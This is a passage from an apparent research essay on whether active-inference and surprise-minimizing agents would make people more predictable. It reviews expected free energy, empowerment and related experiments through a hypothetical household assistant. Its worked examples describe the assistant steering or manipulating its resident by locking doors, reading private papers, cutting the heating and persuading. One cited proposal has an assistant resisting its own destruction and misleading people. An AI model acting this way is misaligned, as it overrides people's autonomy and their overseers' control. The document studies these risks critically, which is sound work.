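The two forms agree because the entropy of the predicted outcomes cancels. Expected surprise against the preferences equals this entropy plus the risk, and Wei shows that the information gain equals the same entropy minus the ambiguity. Subtracting the information gain from the expected surprise therefore leaves risk plus ambiguity.

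This works if the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and has preferences about outcomes. A designer can also specify preferences about hidden causes. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) prove that this makes the score at least as high as it is with preferences about outcomes, provided both sets of preferences fit the same model of how causes produce outcomes. Often they can't both fit. For example, if there are two hidden causes and each produces its typical outcome only 60% of the time, no mixture of the causes can produce one of those outcomes 80% of the time. Solving for the mixture gives impossible "probabilities" of 2 and −1.

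Whether an agent's preferences are about outcomes or their hidden causes matters when the hidden cause is a fact about a person. If an assistant prefers its resident to stay in, an evening at home can satisfy that preference, but an assistant that prefers its resident to be the kind of person who stays in has a reason to change the resident's character.

### Watching first and steering later

Suppose the household assistant knows that its resident is one of two types. A walker goes out on 90% of evenings, a homebody stays in on 90%, and the assistant starts with even odds on each. Its preferences assign 0.6 to the resident staying in and 0.4 to going out. Each evening it can either watch or intervene to keep the resident in, which always succeeds. Intervening reveals nothing about the resident's type, because either type would stay.

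If the assistant watches, it expects a walk with probability one half. The expected surprise against its preferences is 0.71 nats and the expected information gain is 0.37, so G is 0.35 (computed from unrounded figures). G is also the sum of the risk, 0.02, and the ambiguity, 0.33. Keeping the resident in yields no information, so its G is just the surprise, −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Lower is better, so the assistant watches, and the reply is correct about this first evening.

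The table shows what happens as the assistant learns, if it plans one evening at a time.

| Assistant's belief | Expected surprise if it watches | Information gain | G for watching | G for keeping the resident in | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.51 | Watch |
| 90% homebody (after one evening in) | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.51 | Watch |
| 90% walker (after one walk) | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.51 | Keep in |
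| Certainly a homebody | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.51 | Keep in |
| Certainly a walker | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.51 | Keep in |

Valuing information delays the steering by one or two evenings. If the resident goes for a walk on the first evening, the assistant becomes 90% confident that they are a walker and keeps them in from then on. If they stay in, it watches for a second evening. If they stay in again, watching scores 0.53 and the assistant starts keeping them in too, so even a resident who usually stays in loses their occasional walks.

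Other numbers would give a longer delay, but there is only a limited amount to learn about anything fixed. However long the assistant watches, it can gain at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, about which of two equally likely types the resident is, but the advantage of steering recurs every evening. Averaged over the two types, leaving the resident alone scores 0.20 nats an evening worse than keeping them in, or 20 nats over a hundred evenings. Real people have more than one trait to learn, but further observations of each trait yield less and less information. If the assistant is estimating how often the resident goes out on dry evenings, for example, the hundredth dry evening adds only about 0.005 nats.

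Seth and colleagues' own argument for curiosity supports the same conclusion. Their agent explores now to have less prediction error later, and they stress that its actions can change the environment. The assistant could therefore use what it learns about a resident to predict or influence them.

Wei compares an active inference agent with a reward-seeking agent that plans optimally under uncertainty. The optimal planner also explores, but only when what it learns could lead to more reward. A simpler planner that ignores that it could learn from future observations performs worse, and Wei shows that adding an information bonus can close part of the gap. The bonus can also be too large, leaving the agent "distracted" by information that earns it no reward.

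In the example, the resident's free evening is this kind of distraction. Keeping the resident in gives a better preference score whether they are a walker or a homebody, so learning their type can't change which action is best. An optimal planner with the same preferences as its reward would keep the resident in from the first evening. An engineer tuning the assistant to satisfy those preferences might therefore see the watching as a fault and reduce the weight on information.

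The reply is stronger when there is always something new to learn. Suppose that "walker" and "homebody" are moods, and that the resident wakes each day in one or the other at random. Each evening the assistant again starts with even odds on which mood it is, watching always scores 0.35, and the assistant never steers. People have moods, so this is a realistic case in which the assistant's curiosity protects someone indefinitely.

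However, this protection depends on whether the assistant's model includes a variable for the resident's mood. If the model instead treats each evening as a coin flip, watching gives no information about a hidden cause and scores 0.71, so the assistant keeps the resident in from the first night. Left alone, the resident would have gone out equally often whichever model the assistant used.

### What a curious agent may do to people

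Information gain doesn't depend on how the agent gets the information. If the resident's diary would reveal which type they are, reading it offers 0.69 nats, nearly twice what an evening of watching offers. The information term gives no weight to whether the resident minds, but a designer could protect the resident's privacy through the agent's preferences, by giving low preference to outcomes in which the assistant reads private papers.

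An agent can also learn by experimenting. Da Costa and colleagues point out that, without preferences, minimizing expected free energy amounts to optimal experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing the most informative experiment. They describe an agent's curiosity as resolving uncertainty about "what would happen if I did that". Suppose that walkers and homebodies behave alike in a warm flat, but that only homebodies stay in when it is cold. The assistant then has a reason to turn off the heating, because the resident's response would help show which type they are. Few residents would welcome this, even though it wouldn't make their lives more uniform and might make them less so.

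The ambiguity term causes a different problem, because it favours people who are easy to read. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* compares this to the "streetlight effect", in which someone who has lost their keys at night looks first under the streetlight, where it is easy to see whether the keys are there. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, an earlier paper with the same title as Nuijten and colleagues', De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) describe the term as favouring plans that "seek well-predicted observations", which is close to the original worry that agents minimizing prediction error would make people more predictable.

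Suppose a second resident acts to type on only 70% of evenings. Before learning their type, the assistant again expects a walk with probability one half, so the risk is still 0.02. But the ambiguity rises from 0.33 to 0.61, so watching scores 0.63 against 0.51 for keeping the resident in, and the assistant keeps them in from the first evening on. With these preferences, the assistant starts by watching only if the resident acts to type at least 81% of the time, so valuing information gives the least protection to people whose behaviour reveals least about their type.

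An agent can also reduce ambiguity by making a situation easier to interpret. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of switching on a light in a dark room, which seems harmless. But a household assistant might reduce ambiguity by persuading the resident to put every evening's plans in a calendar and stick to them.

### Whether curiosity follows from minimizing free energy

If minimizing free energy always made an agent curious, designers could at least count on the delay before it steers people. Seth and colleagues wrote in their letter that the information terms arise naturally from the mathematics "instead of being bolted on ad hoc". In the same year, three of the letter's four authors cast doubt on this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020).

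Millidge and colleagues trace the usual justification, an argument from consistency, to the 2015 paper and later work. According to the free-energy principle, everything about an organism, including how it chooses plans, changes to lower its free energy. An organism that expected to choose plans on any other basis would contradict the principle, so an organism must expect to choose plans that lower its future free energy. Because the future is uncertain, it has to use the expected value of that free energy.

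Millidge and colleagues object that this does not determine which quantity to use. They start from the ordinary variational free energy, make it depend on a plan, and average it over the outcomes the agent predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future. Writing P̃ for the agent's model of the world, biased towards its preferences, the two candidates for a single future step are:

Free energy of the future = E[ln Q(s|o) − ln P̃(o,s)]

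Expected free energy = E[ln Q(s|π) − ln P̃(o,s)]

The free energy of the future uses the agent's beliefs about hidden causes after it has seen the outcome, whereas expected free energy uses its beliefs from before. This difference reverses the sign of the information gain. The free energy of the future penalizes information gain, just as ordinary variational free energy penalizes moving beliefs far from the prior. An agent that minimizes the free energy of the future therefore pursues its preferences while exploring as little as possible. Expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the information gain, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity it produces is present "by construction".

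They also argue that the free energy of the future is the more natural extension because it remains an upper bound on expected surprise. Expected free energy usually lies below expected surprise, so lowering it does not guarantee lower surprise.

The choice of objective affects the resident. If the assistant updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, the free energy of the future equals the expected surprise relative to its preferences. Keeping the resident in then scores 0.51 and watching scores 0.71. The assistant picks the lower score, so it steers the resident from the first evening.

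Millidge and colleagues wanted to keep curiosity, so they proposed another objective, the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence from the future the agent predicts to the future it prefers. It contains the same information bonus, and they consider its starting point more principled. With exact Bayesian beliefs, it reduces to the risk term alone. In the example, where lower scores are better, watching scores 0.02 at first. Once the assistant knows the resident's type, keeping them in scores 0.51, leaving a homebody alone scores 0.23, and leaving a walker alone scores 0.55. An assistant choosing between these two options would leave the homebody alone but still keep the walker in, so a better derivation of curiosity would not by itself stop the steering.

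Defenders have answered by deriving the formula for expected free energy from more basic assumptions. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* derives it, in the form of risk plus ambiguity, from assumptions about physics. It assumes that a sufficiently detailed description of the environment would determine what a large-scale agent, such as a person, observes and does. It then shows that if the agent's preferences are defined as the paths that it and its surroundings tend to follow, its most likely actions are those with the lowest expected free energy. This is a substantial answer to where the formula comes from, but an agent that steers people could satisfy the same assumptions. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) also traces the formula to the free-energy principle, in a version that deals with whole paths through time. It describes expected free energy as information gain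 with costs or constraints added.

Champion and colleagues looked for a single definition from which all four common versions of expected free energy could be derived. They found one, but they knew of no justification for it, and it restricts which preferences over outcomes an agent can have. Another definition has a known justification but yields only two of the four versions, not including the one that separates information gain from preferences. Wei takes the formula as given and defends it by how closely it approximates optimal planning.

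The most recent answer builds curiosity into the agent's model. De Vries and colleagues start with ordinary variational free energy and add "epistemic priors", which make some plans, states and observations more probable from the outset. One favours plans that keep many future states open, another favours states that produce predictable observations, and a third favours observations that teach the agent about its model's parameters. With these priors, minimizing variational free energy also minimizes the sum of the average expected free energy of the agent's plans and a penalty for changing its beliefs. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) notes that the proof comes without an explicit algorithm, and supplies one. Nuijten and colleagues refined the result in 2026 and tested it.

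This shows that one kind of calculation can handle both perception and curious planning, which was much of the theory's original appeal. But it seems to support Millidge and colleagues on where the curiosity comes from. Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the priors to make the expected free energy appear, rather than choosing them as intuitive preferences. The priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs the agent is still working out, so the agent has to find beliefs and priors that fit each other. A designer who wants a curious agent can include these priors, but minimizing free energy doesn't require them.

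Nuijten and colleagues' other experiments suggest when a designer would have reason to add epistemic priors. In one maze, the agent could take a safe exit worth 0.33 or try for a goal worth 1, and it could first visit a cue that showed which goal was correct. The agent with epistemic priors visited the cue and reached the correct goal in all 200 episodes, while the two agents without them never visited the cue. A standard planner that minimized expected free energy visited it in only 66% of episodes. This planner undervalued the information because it compared fixed sequences of actions, so it could not account for changing course after seeing the cue.

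In a larger task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the squares around it. The agent with epistemic priors succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes. So did one of the two agents without them, whose objective corrects for a planner's tendency to assume that chance events will turn out in its favor. The other, which had neither the priors nor the correction, succeeded in 4%. Nuijten and colleagues attribute the tie to the task, in which the agents came across the information they needed as they moved around, so valuing it separately made no difference. A household assistant may be in much the same position, since its door sensor records every walk whether or not the assistant values information. Leaving out the information term might then not hurt the assistant's performance, but the resident would no longer have even the first evening free.

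## Whether a preference for varied outcomes protects human variety

The household assistant steered its resident mainly because it preferred the resident to spend the evening at home. Its designer could instead give "resident in" and "resident out" equal weight in its preferences. An active inference agent acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers, so one that prefers variety should produce it, or at least not reduce it.

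Defenders of the theory have made similar replies about people. The philosopher Andy Clark argued in *A Nice Surprise?* that evolution and culture have made people expect novelty, so they seek it out. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017) proposed in *The feeling of grip* that people enjoy reducing prediction error faster than they expected to, which draws them towards things they have not yet mastered.

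### Noise, or something to find out

Suppose the resident goes out on half of all evenings, and the assistant knows this and has equal preferences for the resident going out and staying in. As with the resident's moods, whether the assistant leaves the resident alone depends on whether it models the evening's choice as noise or as a hidden state.

If the choice is noise, the assistant has nothing to learn from the door sensor, and expected free energy reduces to the average of −ln P(o), the negative log preference. With even preferences, this term is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for either outcome. A free evening and an evening behind a locked door therefore both score 0.69, and the assistant is indifferent between them.

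Alternatively, the model might contain a hidden variable for what the resident has decided that evening, which the sensor reveals. A free evening still has an expected surprise of 0.69 nats, but the assistant also expects to learn 0.69 nats about the decision, so the two cancel and the score is zero. Because the resident makes a new decision every day, the assistant expects to learn this much every day.

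| Preference (in/out) | Model of the evening's choice | Score if left free | Score if kept in | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | Noise | 0.69 | 0.69 | Either |
| 50/50 | Hidden state | 0 | 0.69 | Leaves the resident free |
| 60/40 | Noise | 0.71 | 0.51 | Keeps the resident in |
| 60/40 | Hidden state | 0.02 | 0.51 | Leaves the resident free |

Splitting the score into risk and ambiguity shows why the preference for an even mix of outcomes does so little when the choice is random. With a locked door the outcome is always "in", so there is no ambiguity, but there are 0.69 nats of risk because the preferred mix is half and half. An open door has no risk but 0.69 nats of ambiguity, so the two doors score the same.

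Indifference protects the resident poorly, because a small saving on the heating bill would be enough to make the agent keep them in. A slight preference for "in" would also be enough. At 51/49, the expected surprise is 0.67 if the agent keeps the resident in and 0.69 if it leaves them free. Any uneven preference has this effect in the noise model, since expected surprise is lowest when the more strongly preferred outcome happens every time. In the hidden-state model, the agent leaves this resident free until the preference for "in" passes 80%.

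The assistant can't learn from observation which model is right, because both give a walk a probability of one half every evening and so assign the same surprise to whatever the resident does. An engineer who simplified the model by deleting variables that don't improve its forecasts would delete the variable that protects the resident.

The result can depend on the scoring formula. Schwartenbeck and colleagues scored only the risk over outcomes, and under that formula an assistant with an even preference favours the free evening in both models. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* instead defines risk over hidden causes. If the only hidden cause in the model is whether the door is locked, and the assistant has no preference about that, the risk is the same either way. The assistant then chooses the less ambiguous option and locks the door, although its preferences are even.

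Even where the preference for varied outcomes works, it acts as a quota for how often each outcome should occur. In the hidden-state model, suppose a resident chooses to go out one evening in ten. The assistant's penalty is 0.37 if it leaves them alone and zero if it can get them out on half of all evenings. The assistant therefore has a reason to push the resident to go out more, even if they are happy at home.

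### Expecting novelty and enjoying progress

Kiverstein and colleagues accept the usual answer to the dark-room problem but think it leaves curiosity unexplained, since a creature could stay fed without ever wanting to play. They explain curiosity by how fast prediction error falls. On their account, people feel good when it falls faster than they have learned to expect, as when a conversation in a new language turns out to be easy, and bad when it falls more slowly, as when a broken leg forces them to use crutches. People can welcome even a large error if they can see how to resolve it.

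On this account, people look for things that are neither too easy nor too hard. Kiverstein and colleagues cite experiments in which newborns attended longest to stimuli of medium complexity, and rats spent more time in parts of a maze slightly more complex than the ones they knew. Some robots work on the same principle, practising a skill while they are improving at it and then moving on. The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues call these temporary opportunities to improve "progress niches", which disappear as they become predictable.

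If this is right about people, it offers some protection against steering, because a resident who enjoys learning would find a fixed routine dull and might resist it. It offers less protection if the assistant works on the same principle. Such an assistant would attend to the resident only while its forecasts were improving. Once it had learned their habits, their behaviour would be either familiar or random to it, and these robots avoid both.

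The assistant could also make progress by steering the resident, because its error falls quickly when it imposes a pattern as well as when it learns one. If the resident used to go out on half of all evenings, as unpredictably as a coin toss, learning could not reduce the assistant's surprise below 1 bit an evening, but keeping the resident in would reduce it to almost none within a few weeks. The pattern would stop being rewarding once the assistant had mastered it, so the assistant would have a reason to upset the routine and impose another, filling the resident's life with novelty that the resident did not choose.

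An expectation of novelty like the one Clark describes also doesn't specify where the novelty should come from. An assistant might satisfy it by letting the resident act on their whims, rearranging the resident's week, or pointing its camera at the street.

### Variety without choice

A preference for variety can also fail to protect variety in each person's behavior if it applies only to the population as a whole. A varied population can consist of wholly predictable people, like the commuters who either always cycle or never do. Suppose a town has 100 people and four evening activities, and a planning system prefers an even mix. The town satisfies this preference if everyone picks an activity at random each evening, and equally well if 25 people always swim, 25 always sing, 25 always play chess and 25 always stay in. A system that also aimed to predict each person would have a reason to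 keep each person to one activity. Much of the research on homogenization by language models compares people with one another, which would not reveal this change.

If the designer applied the preference to each person separately, everyone would have to divide their evenings evenly among the four activities. Someone who has swum every night for twenty years would have to swim less and take up the other three, including chess.

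An agent can also create variety itself. Each evening, the assistant could toss a coin, lock the front door on heads, and set off the smoke alarm on tails until the resident leaves. The resident would go out on half of all evenings, just as before, but the assistant would predict each outcome from the coin. A larger system could do something similar by randomly changing people's shifts, prices or neighbours.

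A further problem arises when an agent learns its preferences from experience. As Kiverstein and colleagues explain the theory, an agent comes to value the states it visits often. Suppose the assistant starts with even preferences, as if it had seen one evening in and one evening out, and adds each new evening to the count. In the noise model, it is indifferent on the first evening. If the resident happens to stay in, the preference for "in" rises to two thirds. Keeping the resident in then scores 0.41 and leaving them free scores 0.75. The assistant picks the lower score and keeps them in, which raises the preference again. One chance evening at home is enough to start this, and after 100 evenings at home the preference stands at 99%. In the hidden-state model, four evenings in at the start are enough, and a resident who goes out half the time has a one in sixteen chance of producing them.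 Researchers have trained agents that use their own history as a target in much this way.

### Valuing what people could do

In all these cases the agent scores what the resident does, when the important thing is what the resident could have done. A quantity called empowerment comes closer to measuring that. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much influence an agent's actions can have on the future. If A is an action and S′ the state that follows, then

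empowerment = max [H(S′) − H(S′|A)]

where the maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. H(S′) is the variety of states that could follow, and H(S′|A) is the uncertainty about the result that remains once the agent has acted. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, stress that empowerment counts only the variety an agent can produce on purpose, excluding random variation, and that the agent need not carry out the actions it counts.

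Applied to the resident, empowerment separates cases that entropy confuses:

| The evening | Entropy of where the resident ends up (bits) | Resident's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Door works, resident goes out half the time | 1 | 1 |
| Door works, resident always chooses to stay in | 0 | 1 |
| The assistant's coin decides | 1 | 0 |
| Door always locked | 0 | 0 |

If the door jams on half of the resident's attempts to leave, their empowerment is 0.32 bits, and repairing the door restores the full bit. The repair makes the flat more predictable and the resident freer. An empowering assistant can therefore favour both orderly surroundings and free people, because it values surroundings that respond predictably to what people do. For example, Tiomkin and colleagues' simulated controller balanced a pendulum upright, with no reward for doing so, by seeking states where its own small pushes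 had large effects.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) makes human empowerment part of an assistant's reward. Its example is a robot that operates four doors. A robot that tries to infer where a person is going may open the wrong door. An empowering robot instead opens the two doors that lead somewhere different. It gains nothing from opening the other two, because one is too small for the person and the other leads to a place they can already reach.

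They tested this in a simulated grid where blocks trapped a person and the assistant could move the blocks but not see the person's goal. With the person boxed in at the centre, the empowering assistant got them to the goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates also succeeded every time when the true goal was one of the two, and took 2.6 steps. When the true goal was not a candidate, the success rate fell to 55%, because the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal and the person waited beside it for ever. In a second test, people steered a simulated spacecraft while the assistant learned to stabilize it, and they landed it more often with the assistant's help.

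For the spacecraft, Du and colleagues replaced empowerment with the variance of the states the craft might end up in, which is easier to compute. They note that this assumes equal noise everywhere. Where the noise is unequal, an assistant could raise the variance by making the craft drift at random, producing the same kind of manufactured variety as the coin toss.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced a method that scales better, in which the assistant earns reward when knowing the human's action helps to predict what happens later. This rewards effective empowerment, which measures the influence of the actions people actually take, whereas empowerment takes the maximum over actions they might take. The resident who always chooses to stay in has an empowerment of 1 bit but an effective empowerment of zero, the same as a prisoner's.

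Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used effective empowerment to train a coding assistant. Programmers have little effective empowerment while writing boilerplate, because the next line is easy to predict, so the assistant should write the boilerplate and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. The researchers cut human-written programs at random points and had a language model score how likely the text after each cut was. The assistant learned to supply the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time, accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

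The assistant takes over where people are predictable and withdraws elsewhere, which is nearly the reverse of the original worry. But it relies on a language model to estimate what is predictable. A better model would confidently predict more of a programmer's decisions, and at a fixed threshold the assistant would start making them. A commuter who takes the bus nine days in ten is also predictable, but may still want to choose how to travel each morning.

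### Where empowerment fails

Other people are part of each person's surroundings, so if orderly surroundings empower a person, an assistant may have a reason to make that person's neighbours orderly.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in small simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to empower the user and measured whether the bystander had lower effective empowerment than with an assistant acting at random. This happened in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities. One assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner, since the user never needed to go there.

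Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to infer the user's goal and help with it. When such an assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, the bystander lost empowerment in 96% of layouts. They hypothesize that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and that freezing the bystander removed it. They did not test this directly, but if they are right, the assistant held a person still for much the same reason that the household assistant locks the door. The empowering assistant with the same ability disempowered the bystander in only 27% of layouts, perhaps because it assumed the bystander would keep moving when it calculated the user's prospects. Training an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment helped the bystander in about half of the layouts where they had previously lost empowerment, but left the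 user worse off.

Empowerment also counts options that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two interfaces for a person who has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. One is a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight options, or 3 bits, per step and 9 bits in total. The other lets the person attain whichever goal they have, but allows only 13 distinguishable courses of events, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment provides the useless switches. Rewiring the useful interface so that each command produces another command's result would not lower its score, though a person who kept using the old commands would never get what they asked for.

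The remedy in Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, is to count attainable goals. For every goal g that a person might have, the assistant estimates C(g), the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, discounted for delay. The person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

with ζ greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, and ignoring delay, two goals that a person can certainly attain are worth 1 bit, while four goals that each succeed half the time are worth nothing. The useless switches are worth nothing either. To protect bystanders, Heitzig and Potham combine different people's power in a way that gives most weight to those with least. At one setting of their formula, no gain to seven other people can make up for taking away one person's last bit.

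They work out how such an assistant would behave in several simple models. It would limit the length of menus, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, it would typically ask for one confirmation before doing something irreversible. It would also make binding commitments, which let people plan around it. So the assistant would make itself more predictable to people, roughly the opposite of the original worry that it would make people more predictable.

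Other likely behaviours are less welcome. The assistant would usually let people pause it but would try to stop them from destroying it, because that would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also mislead people about one another if accurate beliefs would make them cooperate less well. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a closely related proposal with a small gridworld experiment, lists similar side effects and calls for independent attempts to find faults in the approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

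Persuasion changes neither empowerment nor the number of attainable goals. Suppose the assistant starts a film after dinner and remarks on the cold until the resident's walks fall from fifty evenings in a hundred to ten. The door is still unlocked, so the resident could attain either goal by trying and still has a full bit of empowerment. Effective empowerment does fall, from 1 bit to 0.47, but it would fall just as far if the resident had lost interest in walking without any persuasion.

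## Experiments with agents trained to minimize surprise

The household assistant is hypothetical, but researchers have trained real programs to minimize surprise and recorded how they treat their surroundings. The three studies that bear most directly on the argument date from 2019 to 2021. They put surprise-minimizing agents in video games, in a pair of rooms with moving objects, and in charge of electricity prices for an office. These results are early, because all the experiments were simulated and no agent dealt with a real person.

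### Agents that seek the familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only goal was to be in familiar states. (The name is short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning".) After each step of a game, the agent receives the reward

r = log p(s)

where s is the state of the game and p is a simple probability model fitted to the states the agent has seen so far in that round. The reward is surprise with its sign reversed. No designer supplies preferences, so the agent's own history is its target, as it was for the assistant that formed its preferences by counting evenings.

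In Tetris, the model tracks how often each cell of the board has been full. If a cell was empty for 90 of the first 100 steps, finding it empty again carries 0.11 nats of surprise and finding it full carries 2.3. The reward adds up such terms over the whole board. Because the model changes after every step, an agent may do best to accept unfamiliar states for a while if they lead to states it can then keep. In a maze with pursuers, for example, agents accepted extra surprise early on while they looked for the door to a safe room, but they discovered this strategy only when Berseth and colleagues added a separate reward for exploring.

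In Tetris, pieces keep falling, and a careless player's board fills up in new ways. The surprise-minimizing agent learned to clear rows, which keeps the board nearly empty and looking much the same. On a small board with three-square pieces, it eventually played almost perfectly, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. It also learned to dodge fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge. Agents trained to seek novelty did badly in all these environments. In Tetris they built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and in the cliff task the humanoid jumped off.

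Berseth and colleagues also filled the agent's history in advance with a picture of a Tetris board they wanted to see. The agent arranged the pieces to match it, reproducing a box in one test and a checkerboard in another. A history filled with chosen examples thus serves the same function as prior preferences.

### Why stable worlds give the method little to do

Berseth and colleagues chose unstable games, in which surprising things happen even if the agent does nothing in particular. They checked this by estimating how much the entropy of the visited states differed from its value under random play. Negative numbers in the table mean less variety than under random play.

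| Game | Surprise minimizer | Novelty seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Doom (defending a line) | −43.1 | −0.3 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | +1.5 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | +17.2 |
| River Raid | +5.8 | −5.5 |

In Doom, random play is already about as chaotic as the game can get, so the novelty seeker has nothing to add and the surprise minimizer has a lot to remove. In Berzerk, an older Atari game, the positions are reversed. An agent that wants familiar states there can get most of the way by doing nothing clever, so it has no need to learn a skill. (In River Raid the surprise minimizer failed even on its own terms.)

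Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built two worlds in which a surprise-minimizing agent behaved differently. It stood still in a maze where nothing else moved, but in a field of randomly moving butterflies it went around catching them, because a caught butterfly no longer changes what the agent sees. The same objective made the agent passive or interfering depending on how much moved without its help. A home with a person in it is more like the field than the maze, because the person moves independently of the agent.

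Hugessen and colleagues then trained an agent that could choose between raising and lowering entropy. It learned to pick whichever direction gave the larger percentage change from the entropy a random agent would produce. In the maze it explored and found the goal, and in a large field it caught more than half of the butterflies. In a small field it chose to avoid the butterflies, because it could change the entropy about equally in either direction. The researchers presented this as a way to get useful behaviour in any environment, but it would be an unsettling rule for an assistant with full control over a resident's evenings. If a resident goes out half the time, the entropy is 1 bit, which the assistant can only reduce, so it would make the evenings all the same. If a resident goes out on a tenth of evenings, the entropy is 0.47 bits, which the assistant can cut by 100% or raise by 113%,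 so it would send the resident out more often.

In Doom, the surprise-minimizing agents also learned to end each round as fast as possible, because every new round began in a similar state. Berseth and colleagues had to make the agent invulnerable to prevent this. In Tetris, they let the round continue after a loss so that agents wouldn't pile the pieces into a single tower to lose quickly. Ending rounds early is a version of the dark-room problem. Preventing it forced the agent to control its surroundings, as did penalizing the household assistant for a blank sensor reading.

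### The two-room world

Unlike a Tetris player, who sees the whole board, a household assistant can't see its resident once they leave home. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, studied agents that see only part of their world. Their main test has two rooms, one empty and one containing particles that bounce off the walls. The larger version measures 15 by 15 cells and has five particles, and the agent sees only the 5-by-5 area around itself. The agent can "tag" a particle within view, which stops the particle permanently but earns no reward in itself.

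Rhinehart and colleagues gave most of their agents a learned model that turns images into beliefs about what is where, including things out of view. The agents differed in the quantity they tried to raise or lower. A simplified case shows why that matters. Suppose a single object jumps at random among four cells at every step, and the agent can hide where it sees nothing, watch all four cells, or stop the object. Leaving aside the first few steps, the quantities in bits are:

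| What the agent does | Entropy of its images | Information gained per step | Entropy of the object's believed positions over the whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Watches | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stops the object | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that minimizes surprise in its images does equally well by hiding and by stopping the object, and hiding is easier. An agent that seeks information watches the object, and stopping the object would leave it with nothing more to learn. The last column shows the entropy of the mixture of the agent's beliefs from every step. Rhinehart and colleagues call this the entropy of the latent states that the agent visits ("latent" because the agent infers them instead of seeing them directly). Hiding doesn't lower this entropy, because the agent still believes that the object is moving around somewhere. Watching doesn't lower it either, because the object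 keeps turning up in different places.

The trained agents behaved much as expected from the table. The agent that minimized surprise in its observations, using Berseth and colleagues' reward, often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. The agent that sought information found the particles and kept them in view but did not stop them. Two agents designed to make the latent states they visited less varied searched for the particles and stopped them. An agent that sought empowerment looked at the particles somewhat more often than a randomly acting agent did but otherwise left them alone.

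The two agents that stopped the particles had slightly different rewards. Rhinehart and colleagues' main method, Intrinsic Control via Information Capture, rewards the agent for keeping its current belief close to the average of its beliefs so far:

r = −KL(current belief ‖ average belief)

In the four-cell case, this formula gives hiding the same score as stopping the object, because a belief that is always evenly spread never departs from its own average. The evidence that such an agent goes out and finds things therefore has to come from the training runs rather than the formula. The other successful agent's reward was the average log probability of its current belief under its past beliefs, plus a bonus for information.

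Rhinehart and colleagues trained each method three times from different random starting points (seeds). After five million steps, they ran each trained agent 50 times, for 150 runs per method. They measured the share of particles stopped, the share in view, and the entropy of the particles' true positions. The last measure is the most useful here, because hiding or learning can lower an agent's own surprise without stopping any particles. Since the 150 runs come from only three trained agents, one poor training run can shift the average a good deal. But the differences between methods were large, and similar ones appeared in two other worlds, a Doom arena with approaching monsters and a 3D room with a bouncing box.

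### Curiosity with and without a wish for stability

The information seeker's restraint supports the reply that agents which value information would leave people free, but the bouncing box experiment limits that support. The agent that valued both familiar beliefs and information could have frozen the box. Instead, it tended to trap the box against a wall, where it rattled back and forth. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the agent let the box keep moving a little because the movement supplied information. If so, valuing information led the agent to allow the box some movement, but not to leave it free.

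Unlike particles, people can be prompted to reveal their goals. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) designed a robot that helps a cook without knowing which of 30 recipes the cook has in mind. It looks for "critical decision points", where different recipes require different next steps, and chooses its own actions to bring the cook to one sooner. In a demonstration with a real robot and one of the researchers as the cook, the robot did jobs common to most recipes and left the cook the steps that would reveal the recipe.

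In Ghose and colleagues' cooking simulation, a robot using the method wasted 0.7 steps per meal, compared with 7.0 for a robot that sought information in a more standard way. The method also helped a robot catch the hider sooner in a game of hide-and-seek. In both tasks, the robot got its information by influencing its partner, which the information seeker in the two-room world could not do.

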